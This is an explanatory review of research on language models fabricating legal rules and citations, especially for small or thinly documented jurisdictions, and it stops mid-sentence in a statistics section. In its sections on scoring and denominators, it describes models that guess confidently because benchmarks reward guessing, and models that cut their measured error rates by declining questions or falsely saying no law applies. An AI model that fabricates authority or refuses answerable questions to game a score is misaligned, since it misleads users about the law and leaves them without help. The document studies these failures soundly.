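# Do AI models invent more law for small and thinly documented legal systems?

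## What counts as fabricated law and how the rate is calculated

Lawyers, officials and members of the public ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the law. The large language models behind these chatbots sometimes produce answers containing rules that no legislature passed or cases that no court decided. Researchers usually call these errors "hallucinations". *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations.

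AI models' training text includes a great deal about American law and perhaps very little about the law of Malta or the fishing rules of a single province, so one might suspect that the models invent more law where they have less to draw on. Testing this requires deciding what counts as an invention and which total to divide the number of inventions by. Published studies differ on both.

### How a model arrives at an answer

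*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a function that turns a text prompt into a text response. The model has learned from its training text how probable each next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes picks less probable ones.

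This procedure does not involve looking anything up. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges that public chatbots do not draw their answers from authoritative databases, and that their view of the law is often based heavily on American and historic material. A model can easily produce something that looks like an article number whether or not the article exists. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

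This is closed-book answering, in which the model works only from what it learned in training. With retrieval, software first searches a collection of legal texts or the web and places what it finds in the prompt. Retrieval reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, and it introduces new ones. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal AI systems that use search tools, gives the examples of a model that receives five relevant statutes but reads only the first, and of one that misreads a case date of 2018 as 2008. Search can also find only what someone has put in the index. A retrieval test measures the search engine and the collection as well as the model, so a score on it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a closed-book test, and vice versa.

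### Statutes, regulations, cases and pinpoints

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, usually in numbered sections or articles. An implementing regulation contains more detailed rules, often including fees, forms and thresholds, that a minister or agency makes under a power in the statute. Case law consists of court decisions. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it. Civil-law systems are based on codes, and the formal force of their court decisions varies.

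A pinpoint reference gives the exact article and paragraph of a statute, or the exact page of a judgment. "830 F.3d at 514" refers to page 514 in volume 830 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. With 511 in place of 514, the case is still real, but the page may no longer support the point. Liu and colleagues cite a federal court in Ohio that told a lawyer in 2024 it would disregard case citations without pinpoints.

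Testers should count laws and precedents separately. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of the precedents in the models' answers were false, against 14.8% of the laws. Its counts imply a pooled rate of about 22%, because the answers cited nearly six times as many laws as precedents. In a country where legal answers rely heavily on precedents, the pooled rate would be far higher even if both error rates were the same as in Japan.

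### The kinds of error

A fabrication is a specific statement or citation of law, presented as fact, that the law does not support. For example, an answer that gives China's general limitation period for civil claims (the time a person has to sue) as two years is a fabrication even if it cites no article, because the period is three years.

An invented authority is a cited statute, article or case that does not exist. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "Article 1300" of China's Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. A wrong authority exists but does not contain what the answer attributes to it. Article 1062 of the same code governs spouses' joint property, so an answer that cites it for their joint debts is wrong, even though the subject is closely related. Some errors are hard to place in either group. In a Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with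 a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Liu and colleagues put such mismatches in a separate category, and anyone building a test has to decide how to classify them before counting errors.

A rule can stop being law through repeal or when a court overrules the decision that created it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of the American "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which came from the Supreme Court's *Casey* decision and ended when the Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs*. A model that still applies the test is describing real law that is out of date.

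A wrong-country answer applies the rules of a jurisdiction other than the user's. A jurisdiction is any territory or body with its own law, such as a country, state, city or financial free zone. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of presenting a California trial court's order as controlling law in a British Columbia housing dispute.

A model accepts a false premise when it answers a user's question as if a mistaken assumption in it were true. For example, a model may give reasons when asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, though she joined the majority. A trap question tests for this weakness by asking about a rule or article that does not exist, and the correct answer is that there is none.

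A test that uses questions with false premises should also include ordinary questions. Dahl and colleagues asked four models for the year in which a case was overruled when no court had overruled it, and about dissents that judges had never written. Meta's Llama 2 did very well, but often because it wrongly said that the case or the judge did not exist. When asked simply whether a real case existed, the models tended to answer yes to everything, which can look like knowledge unless the test also includes made-up cases.

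### Judging an answer against the world

Dahl and colleagues distinguish three kinds of hallucination. A response may conflict with the prompt, as when a model mischaracterises a judgment the user has pasted in. It may depart from the training text, as a creative legal argument does. Or it may conflict with the facts of the world, as any misstatement of the law does. They measured only the third kind, because a lawyer can never use a false account of binding law, though a novel analogy may sometimes be welcome.

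The distinction between matching the training text and being correct matters most for thinly covered law, meaning law about which little text was available to train models. If a model trained mostly on Californian tenancy law repeats it to a tenant in Vancouver, the answer counts as fabrication because it conflicts with the law that applies there, even though it matches the training text. Retrieval does not eliminate fabrication, because a model can misreport the documents it is given. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gives the examples of a misstated holding (the rule that a case decides) and a legal standard attributed to the wrong authority.

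Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a finer test, which they call legal warrant. They break an answer into its consequential claims, those that could change what the user does, and check each against the authority offered for it. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply to the jurisdiction and facts in question, and be current on the relevant date. It must also have the status the answer gives it, so an answer that presents a dissent as a ruling fails. Invented authority fails on existence, wrong authority on support, a repealed provision on currency, and an answer based on the wrong country's law on applicability.

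Their leading example shows why the extra questions are needed. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. The generated answer is yes, with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists and does set a 30-day deadline for appeals, but the next subparagraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A checker who only looked up the citation would pass the answer, and a user who believed it might give up on day 31 with about a month left to appeal.

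The proposal also grades how the system responds. Depending on the case, the system should answer, narrow the answer, ask for a missing fact, warn, abstain or correct the user's premise. A blanket refusal fails whenever a supportable answer was available.

So far the scheme is supported more by argument than by data. The pilot used six prompts with three hand-written answers each, which yielded 42 pairs of claim and authority. It tested no deployed model, and every default answer was written to cite a real and topical source, so the gap between checking citations and checking warrant was built in. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that the pilot shows only that annotators can tell the labels apart, not how common each failure is. They estimate that a test of 250 prompts would take 125 to 250 expert hours, which may be hard to find where few lawyers practise the law in question. The scheme does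 suit other legal systems in one respect, because it requires a list of source types drawn up for each system instead of American categories such as dicta and persuasive authority.

### Small, less-used and specialised are different things

Small countries, less-used languages and specialised regulation are overlapping but separate problems, although people who worry about thin coverage tend to treat them as one. Iceland is small and has its own language, while Barbados is also small but legislates in English. American rules on bankruptcy appeals are specialised, but they belong to a very large English-language legal system.

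None of the three guarantees thin coverage, either. Delaware has only about a million inhabitants, but it is the legal home of many American corporations, and Dahl and colleagues found comparatively few errors for the federal appeals court whose territory includes it. In a country of more than a billion people, the statute search tool that Zhou and colleagues gave their systems rarely finds local regulations. This gap in a search index does not prove a gap in training text, but it shows how uneven the documentation of a single large country can be. A court's reputation does not reliably predict accuracy either. The models that Dahl and colleagues tested did worst on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally regard as the most influential appeals court.

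Iceland and England differ in size, language and the amount of available text. If a study compared the two and found more fabricated law for Iceland, it could not show which of those differences mattered.

### A percentage of what?

Suppose a model receives 100 legal questions. It answers 50 correctly, fabricates law in 30 and abstains on 20, meaning that it declines to answer or says it knows of no such provision. The 30 fabricated answers are 30% of all questions, 37.5% of the 80 answers given, and 60% of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly. Studies have published versions of all three as a "hallucination rate".

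The share of all questions answered with fabricated law shows how many users in a hundred would come away with false law. "Fabrication rate" means this share when no other base is named. Dahl and colleagues calculated their rates this way, counting abstentions as non-hallucinations, and *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does the same. The weakness of this measure is that a model that declined every question would get a perfect score of zero.

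The fabrication rate among answers given is useful to a reader who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, excludes abstentions from the denominator of one of its rates. The rate among answers given means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answered. In this example, coverage is 80%, and 80% of 37.5% is 30%, the rate across all questions.

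Dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not answer correctly measures its tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used this rate in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test that includes law. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but of the remaining questions, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and GPT-5 81%, or about 39% and 49% of all questions. The rate is useful for choosing between models but does not measure how much a model knows. For the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest rate, 1%, for the very small MiniCPM5-1B, while the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

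This last measure can hide a difference in how much law a model invents for different jurisdictions. Suppose the same model gets 100 matching questions about a second jurisdiction, has the correct answer to fewer of them, and guesses just as readily when it lacks the answer.

| Test | Correct | Fabricated or wrong | Declined | Of all questions | Of answers given | Of questions not answered correctly |
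|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First jurisdiction (invented figures) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Second jurisdiction (invented figures) | 20 | 48 | 32 | 48% | 71% | 60% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, general facts | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini, general facts | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |

People in the second jurisdiction receive 48 false answers where people in the first receive 30, but the right-hand column is the same for both. A tester can use false answers as a share of all questions to judge whether thin coverage harms users, and the right-hand column to judge whether the model detects gaps in its knowledge equally well in both places. Publishing the three raw counts lets readers calculate either figure.

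The lower rows come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* and compare two 2025 models on a test of general facts. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests are scored this way, and that developers who optimise for them end up with models that guess.

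The rate depends on the unit of counting as much as on the base. Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from 92 prompts, and reported false citations as a share of all case citations. The rate was 1.23% for the GPT-4o releases of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At the higher rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain 1.3 false ones on average. That rate is a minimum, because they counted only cases that do not exist and names that do not match their reference. Zhou and colleagues counted whole runs. With one set of search tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one substantive legal error in 88% of its runs, but on average it made only 26% of the kinds of error that it could have made. Both figures come from the same outputs, on questions that the team had largely selected for difficulty.

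*HalluScore* (2026) classes a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model sounds confident, and as a mere error if it expresses uncertainty. If 10 of the 30 fabricated answers in the worked example were hedged, this rule would cut the rate to 20%. The rule is reasonable if the doubt concerns the particular point. A stock line at the end about consulting a lawyer should not count, because a model could then bring its rate down to zero by adding that line to every answer, without getting any more law right.

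Calculating the rate this way requires knowing the correct answers. When no database contained them, Dahl and colleagues asked a model the same question twice at a higher temperature and looked for contradictions, since two contradictory answers cannot both be true. This method gives only a minimum rate because it misses false answers that the model repeats. Researchers without an official, searchable text of the local law may have few other options.

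## Why scarce training text would lead a model to fabricate

Scarce training text could lead a model to fabricate law in two steps. The model first fails to learn a rule, then answers a question about it anyway. Researchers have better evidence for the first step than for the second, and nearly all the evidence for both concerns trivia, biographies and academic references rather than law.

### Rare facts are hard to learn and hard to recall

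*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' answers to trivia questions, such as which city Dante was born in, with the text the models were trained on. The "long tail" is the many facts that each appear only rarely. Software identified the people, places and things in each training document, and a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, here Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since in a hand check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

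Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder.

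To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

Among the rarest questions, the number of documents that mentioned a question's subject but not its answer did not predict accuracy. By analogy, thousands of web pages about a tenancy statute will not teach a model the statute's appeal deadline unless some of them state it. Even a famous statute can therefore have provisions that the training text barely covers.

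Larger models do better on thinly documented topics, but even the largest one tested in a recent study did much worse on such a topic than on a well-documented one. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 on whether it was real, accurate and relevant, and used the number of published works on a topic as a stand-in for the amount of training text. Across 16 models of known size, size explained 42% of the variation in scores, and the number of works on a topic explained another 18%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Their fitted curve implies that a model would need about 30 times as many parameters to score 0.90 on the second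 topic. A checking service that Smith co-founded scored the references, though in a comparison with human reviewers it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

The type of error also changed with model size. The checking service fully verified 72% of the references from the largest Llama model and could not verify 13%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it fully verified 30% and could not verify 42%. The rest were real works with a wrong year, author or journal. If the same pattern holds for law, a model should invent authorities where it has learned almost nothing, and cite the wrong provision of a real statute or misstate its contents where it has learned a little.

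A model can fail to recall a fact that it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave models the opening of a Wikipedia passage and counted the next fact as stored if the model could complete it. They then asked ordinary questions about the stored facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. When it answered without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited. Reasoning before answering narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5, so anyone testing a model on local law should record whether reasoning was switched on. But the subject of even an obscure Wikipedia page is probably better documented than a harbour authority's fee schedule, so models could have stored a far smaller share of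 local law.

Partial recall is a particular danger in law. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on rare facts with more than one verified answer. The three strongest models recalled at least one answer on more than 97% of questions, but the best of the very large open models recalled every answer on only 52%. A model can similarly recall a legal rule without its exception, and it will then state the rule with no sign that anything is missing.

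Some results do not fit the idea that scarce training text leads to fabrication. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models assign standard medical codes to phrases. It found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a concept appeared in hospital discharge summaries and how often the models fabricated its code, though frequencies in training text may differ. Article numbers, like medical codes, are arbitrary labels, so models might cite the wrong article even for well-known laws. A test that marks the rule and the article number separately would detect this. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that the effect of a subject's popularity depended on the model. Llama 4 Scout recalled less than 10% of the facts about popular and obscure subjects alike.

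### Why good prediction of text leads to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason why a base model that lacks a fact will often make something up instead of acknowledging the gap. A base model has been trained to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into a chatbot.

Their argument uses a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen exactly once. The next sighting then has about a 20% chance of being a new species. In the same way, the share of training documents whose fact appears nowhere else estimates how often new text will state a fact absent from the training data. A model that predicts text well must leave about that much probability for unseen facts. The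 training data doesn't show which unseen statements are true, so the model spreads the probability over many plausible ones, nearly all of them false.

The exact result is that, for any training method, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$H \ge M - C - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here H is the share of the model's output that states a falsehood, n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by n. C measures miscalibration and is zero if the statements to which the model gives a particular probability appear in real text with that probability on average. The number s describes how heavily plausible falsehoods outnumber truths, with at most e⁻ˢ true statements for each plausible false one.

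The theorem rests on strict assumptions: the training documents are independent draws from an unchanging world, each contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, though a weaker version relaxes this last condition. Most importantly, it assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that no pattern lets the model work them out. Filing fees and article numbers are close to arbitrary, but a model can often infer a general principle of contract law from related legal systems.

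The table compares two hypothetical statutes. The training text contains 100,000 statements about the Tenancy Act, 500 of which give a rule that appears nowhere else. It contains 100 statements about the Harbour Dues Act, 60 of which give such a rule. The last column shows the formula's final term for a guarantee that holds 99% of the time.

| | Statements in training text | Rules stated exactly once | M | Allowance for sample size |
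|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy Act | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 2 points |
| Harbour Dues Act | 100 | 60 | 60% | 62 points |
| 10,000 acts like the Harbour Dues Act | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 60% | 0.6 points |

The best estimate is that a calibrated base model would fabricate in about 60% of its statements about the Harbour Dues Act and about 0.5% of those about the Tenancy Act. But the theorem guarantees no minimum for the Harbour Dues Act alone, because with only 100 statements the allowance cancels out the 60%. It does guarantee one for large groups of thinly covered laws. If every rule in the 10,000 acts sets a fee between 1 and 10,000 euros, each true statement has 9,999 false alternatives, which lowers the guaranteed minimum by another 3 points. The minimum is then about 56%, less any miscalibration.

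The table treats the statements about each act as a separate sample. Kalai and Vempala's version for several kinds of fact instead divides by the total number of training documents, so it gives false statements of each kind as a share of everything the model writes.

The theorem gives the scarcity hypothesis only limited support. It describes a model that writes about each law as often as the training text does. A statute that no document mentions adds nothing to M, yet people in the place it governs will ask about it. The theorem also doesn't explain invented references to works that many documents cite. Kalai and Vempala point out that books and articles usually appear repeatedly in training text, and suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause of invented references. The same reasoning would apply to leading court cases. Finally, the formula gives only a minimum, so it can't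 be used to calculate the fabrication rate for a country's law. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an attempt to turn the inequality into an equation produced coefficients that varied widely with the type of model, its size and the data.

### Why later training does not remove the guessing

Developers give base models further training, known as post-training, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know", but they stress that it shows errors to be inevitable only for base models. For example, a system that answered questions on a fixed list and declined all others would never fabricate.

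They argue that test scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving the right harbour fee. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else, including declining to answer, earns zero, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, and any chance of being right makes it the better choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess at the harbour fee with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 9, or −8 points.

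This incentive does not depend on jurisdiction. If it were the whole explanation, models would guess equally readily across real jurisdictions, as they did for the two invented ones in the earlier table. Jackson and colleagues found large differences in guessing between models, which suggests that developers have considerable control over this second step.

### Does fabrication peak at partial familiarity?

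A model may also decline to answer more often when a name is completely unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of familiarity inside Google's small Gemma 2 models, using sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal activity into simpler components. Some components were active almost only for athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for those it could not.

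They then changed the signals artificially. Strengthening the "unknown" component in the smaller model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "known" component made it fabricate facts about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player it had declined to answer about before. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that can cause hallucinations when it misfires.

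This suggests how a model could fabricate more when it has seen a little text about a law than when it has seen none. If a statute's name appears often enough in training text to be familiar, but its contents rarely appear, the model may invent an answer instead of declining. Invented figures for three laws illustrate this. For an unknown law, the model can correctly answer 2% of questions and declines 70% of the rest, so it fabricates on 29% of all questions. For a half-known law, it can correctly answer 30% but declines only 10% of the rest, so it fabricates on 63%. For a well-known law, it can correctly answer 90% and declines 10% of the rest, so it fabricates on 9%. If a middle-sized jurisdiction's laws are half-known and a tiny one's are unknown, the middle-sized jurisdiction would have the higher fabrication rate.

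Whether real models behave like this is still unclear. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name between known and unknown, so their experiment could not reveal a peak. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted a small Llama model's answers by the popularity of their subject. False answers fell from 95% for the least popular group to 48% for the most popular, but false answers that drew on real associations with the subject rose from 1% to 14%. The supposed peak depends on the model declining the least familiar questions, and those figures include no abstentions, so they cannot settle the matter. A legal test of the idea would need at least three levels of coverage and would have to let the model abstain.

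If models do decline more often when asked about obscure names, they might have a low fabrication rate for small jurisdictions but give users there little help. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a study of models adapted to Polish, warns that systems that use familiarity to decide when to answer will decline more often on rarely mentioned subjects.

### How uneven is the supply of legal text?

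General training collections lean heavily towards English. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection that Kandpal and colleagues analysed, is mostly English, and ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection built to be multilingual, contains 490 gigabytes of English. Collecting more of the same kind of web text may not help much, because facts that were rare in one of the five collections Kandpal and colleagues compared were usually rare in the others. When they ranked trivia facts by the number of relevant documents in each collection, the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

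Multilingual collections of legal text, such as MultiLegalPile, are only a rough guide to how much a chatbot learned about each country's law, because the amount of text per country partly reflects what the collectors could download. Population is also a rough guide, as Delaware shows. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training text, so the cleanest method is to test an open model whose training text is public and count the documents that state each rule, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia.

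### Other explanations for the same errors

A higher fabrication rate for a small country would not by itself show that scarce text was the cause. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) compares answers about Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and offers scarcity as a possible explanation but does not test it. At least four other causes could produce the same result.

A model may give false answers because it thoroughly learned a version of the law that has since been amended. Those answers would match the old text and cluster in provisions amended shortly before or after the model's training data ended. If scarce training text were the cause, errors would also appear in old, unamended provisions, and some answers would match no version of the law. To distinguish these causes, a tester can compare amended and unamended sections of the same statute, or ask what the rule was on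 an earlier date. Familiarity signals may do little to prevent errors caused by amendment, because an amended statute usually keeps its well-known name.

**Law scattered over many instruments.** One country may put its family law in a single code while another spreads it over a dozen acts. Scattering should mainly cause citation errors, where the model states the right rule but attaches it to the wrong act. If scarce training text is the cause, the model should get the rule itself wrong too. Comparing codified and scattered areas of law that have similar amounts of text would help separate the two effects. Scattering cannot fully explain Curran and colleagues' results, since the models cited a larger number of different laws for London than for Sydney but fabricated more for Sydney.

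Training text is scarce partly because some official texts are not online, but commentary on those laws may still be plentiful. A model that learned from commentary should get the gist right but the exact wording, amounts and pinpoint citations wrong. A government that puts its older laws online creates a natural experiment, because models trained afterwards should improve more on those laws than on laws that were already available. Missing texts can also inflate the measured rate of fabrication, because a checker who cannot find a real provision may record it as invented. If this is happening, a second check against the printed gazette should lower the rate.

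Some questions require the model to combine a statute, a regulation made under it and perhaps a local rule. The tester can ask about each layer separately. If the model gets every layer right but the combined answer wrong, it has a reasoning problem. The tester can also supply all the relevant texts, which should remove most errors caused by scarcity but leave many of those caused by layering. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the passage that contained the answer, the disadvantage on rare facts disappeared. Even a well-developed body of law can be hard for models. International human rights law, for example, combines treaties with official interpretations and expert reports. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading models scored only about 50% to 57% in a pilot on the right to water, although the pilot tested legal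 reasoning, not fabrication.

Small jurisdictions may have several of these problems at once, and their law may also be more difficult. Local lawyers can help rule out difficulty by answering the same questions with the texts in front of them. Scarcity becomes the most likely cause if the lawyers do equally well on well-documented and thinly documented provisions, the model does much worse on the thinly documented ones, and its shortfall grows as the number of documents stating a rule falls.

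## Comparing places by asking about the same everyday legal problems

Testing whether models fabricate more law for Sydney than for Los Angeles requires comparable questions for both cities. Sections picked at random from each place's statute book would not be comparable, because statute books differ too much in size and subject. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, collected the statutes of all 50 American states and counted 4,700 sections for Illinois and nearly 160,000 for California. If a state has legislated at length on irrigation districts, a random sample will contain many questions about them, and a high error rate could reflect the subject instead of the state. Such a sample would also be a poor measure of the answers that tenants and employees get.

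### Starting from the problem instead of the statute

Comparative lawyers, who study the differences between legal systems, faced this difficulty long before anyone tested language models. Many of them rely on functionalism, which compares how legal systems solve the same practical problem. *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* (Michaels, 2006) explains that the shared problem provides the basis for comparison. Two rules are comparable if they do the same job, even if they have different names and belong to different parts of the law. In the 1960s, Rudolf Schlesinger of Cornell University applied this idea by giving scholars from several countries the same hypothetical problems and asking how their own legal systems would solve them.

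If a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China, the minor may be able to cancel it in California, and it may need a legal representative's consent in Germany (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *CrossLex*). A tester who searched all three statute books for "ratification" could miss that these rules cover the same problem.

Michaels criticizes comparative lawyers for mixing several incompatible ideas of a law's "function" when they use the method. Michaels considers the method's most defensible form strong for comparing laws but weak for deciding which law is better. That weakness doesn't matter here, because measuring errors doesn't require deciding whether London or Sydney has the better rule on tenants' deposits. A more relevant limit is that one legal system may solve a problem by statute and another by case law or outside the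 law altogether, so a test that requires a statutory provision suits places with detailed codes.

### One hundred problems in three cities

Curran and colleagues used functionalism to compare models' knowledge of the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 posts from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe legal problems, with 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each post as a sentence or two of facts and a question, and removed words that gave away the location, such as "DMV", the American vehicle licensing office. In one rewritten post, a tenant's lease has ended, the landlord still has the deposit after 45 days, and the question is how long the landlord may keep it.

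They then set every problem in each city and put it to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models behind the leading chatbots in late 2024. The prompt contained no legal texts. It asked for an answer, a pinpoint reference to a law that supported it, and a summary of the law at that reference. Each model answered each question ten times, and the team marked only the most frequent response, which produced 900 marked answers. (Responses that recurred more often also contained fewer errors.)

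Two team members, both qualified lawyers, looked up each cited provision and compared it with the model's summary. They counted a summary that was right in most essential respects but not all as a minor hallucination. For example, on the deposit question, one model correctly gave California's 21-day limit but cited paragraph (g)(1) of the relevant section instead of (h)(1). They counted anything worse as a major hallucination. In a Sydney example, a model wrote that a court may issue a warrant for a defendant who fails to appear, but cited a section about applications to the Supreme Court after parole was revoked. If a model answered that no written law applied, the lawyers labeled the answer separately as "no law".

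A court in Sydney may well be able to issue such a warrant, but the cited section doesn't say so. The lawyers checked whether each summary matched its citation, not whether the advice was correct, so some answers marked as a "major hallucination" may still have given the right rule. Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist. The other errors were far more common, and were either citations to non-existent provisions of real laws or false summaries of real laws.

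Both lawyers independently marked 216 of the answers. Excluding the "no law" answers, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call anything above 0.6 substantial, though it leaves room for disagreement about individual answers. Random marking mistakes would tend to blur a real difference between cities, but a systematic difference in strictness could create a false one. The whole team worked at the University of Melbourne, so the markers may have noticed errors in Australian law more easily.

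The table shows the number of hallucinations per 100 answers, with major ones in brackets. The bottom row gives the same figures as percentages of 300 answers.

| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45 (25) | 57 (36) | 65 (46) |
| GPT-4o | 43 (13) | 58 (40) | 55 (38) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 (34) | 49 (36) | 63 (54) |
| All three | 45% (24%) | 55% (37%) | 61% (46%) |

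The overall order of the cities hides differences between the models. All three did best on Los Angeles, though Gemini did about as well on London. Claude and Gemini did worst on Sydney, while GPT-4o did slightly worse on London than on Sydney.

### Could chance explain the differences?

Curran and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if place made no difference. The models made 136 errors for Los Angeles, 164 for London and 183 for Sydney, or 483 in all. If place made no difference, each city would be expected to have 161 errors and 139 answers without an error. The squared differences from 161 are 625, 9 and 484, which add up to 1,118. The counts of answers without an error differ from 139 by the same amounts, so

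$$\chi^2 = \frac{1118}{161} + \frac{1118}{139} \approx 14.99$$

With three cities, chance alone would produce a value above 5.99 less than 5% of the time, and a value of 14.99 or higher about six times in 10,000.

This shows that the three rates are unlikely to be equal, but not that every city differs from every other. Los Angeles and Sydney are 16 points apart, a clear difference when the two are compared separately. London and Sydney are only six points apart, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

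The evidence is weaker for the individual models. For all errors, only Claude's chi-square value of 8.21 is significant at the 5% level, while GPT-4o's 5.05 and Gemini's 5.65 are not. For major errors, all three values are significant, at 9.62 for Claude, 21.42 for GPT-4o and 10.01 for Gemini. The evidence that places differ is therefore stronger for major errors than for slightly wrong subsection numbers.

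The hallucination rates also depend on the choice of denominator. Curran and colleagues included replies that no written law applied in the denominator but never counted them as hallucinations, so a model could lower its rate by giving such replies. They made up 75 of Gemini's 300 answers, compared with ten of GPT-4o's and one of Claude's. Some may have been correct, since case law governs some problems. But Claude cited a law for nearly every question, which suggests that many of Gemini's denials were false.

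Excluding the "no law" answers raises Gemini's Sydney rate from 63% (63 of 100) to 83% (63 of 76). Its rate also rises to 64% for Los Angeles and 66% for London. Across all three cities, Gemini goes from 53% to 71% and falls from second place to a distant last, while GPT-4o and Claude barely change. The order of the cities stays the same for every model, but the differences between them become clearer. The chi-square value rises to 6.6 for GPT-4o and 7.8 for Gemini, so the differences are now significant at the 5% level for all three models. The results for individual models therefore depend on how one treats answers that the lawyers did not mark as right or wrong.

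### Matched questions need a matched test

The chi-square test assumes that the 900 answers are independent, but they are not. Three models answered each question about each city, and in about 40% of cases all three cited the same law. If a provision is hard for one model, it is probably hard for the others, so 300 answers about Sydney carry less information than answers to 300 different questions would. Treating the answers as independent makes the pooled result look more certain than it is.

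Using the same problems in every city has the opposite effect. Some problems are hard everywhere, and a test that compares each problem with its own counterpart removes that source of variation. McNemar's test does this by using only the problems that a model gets wrong in one place and right in the other. With b problems wrong only in London and c wrong only in Los Angeles, its value is

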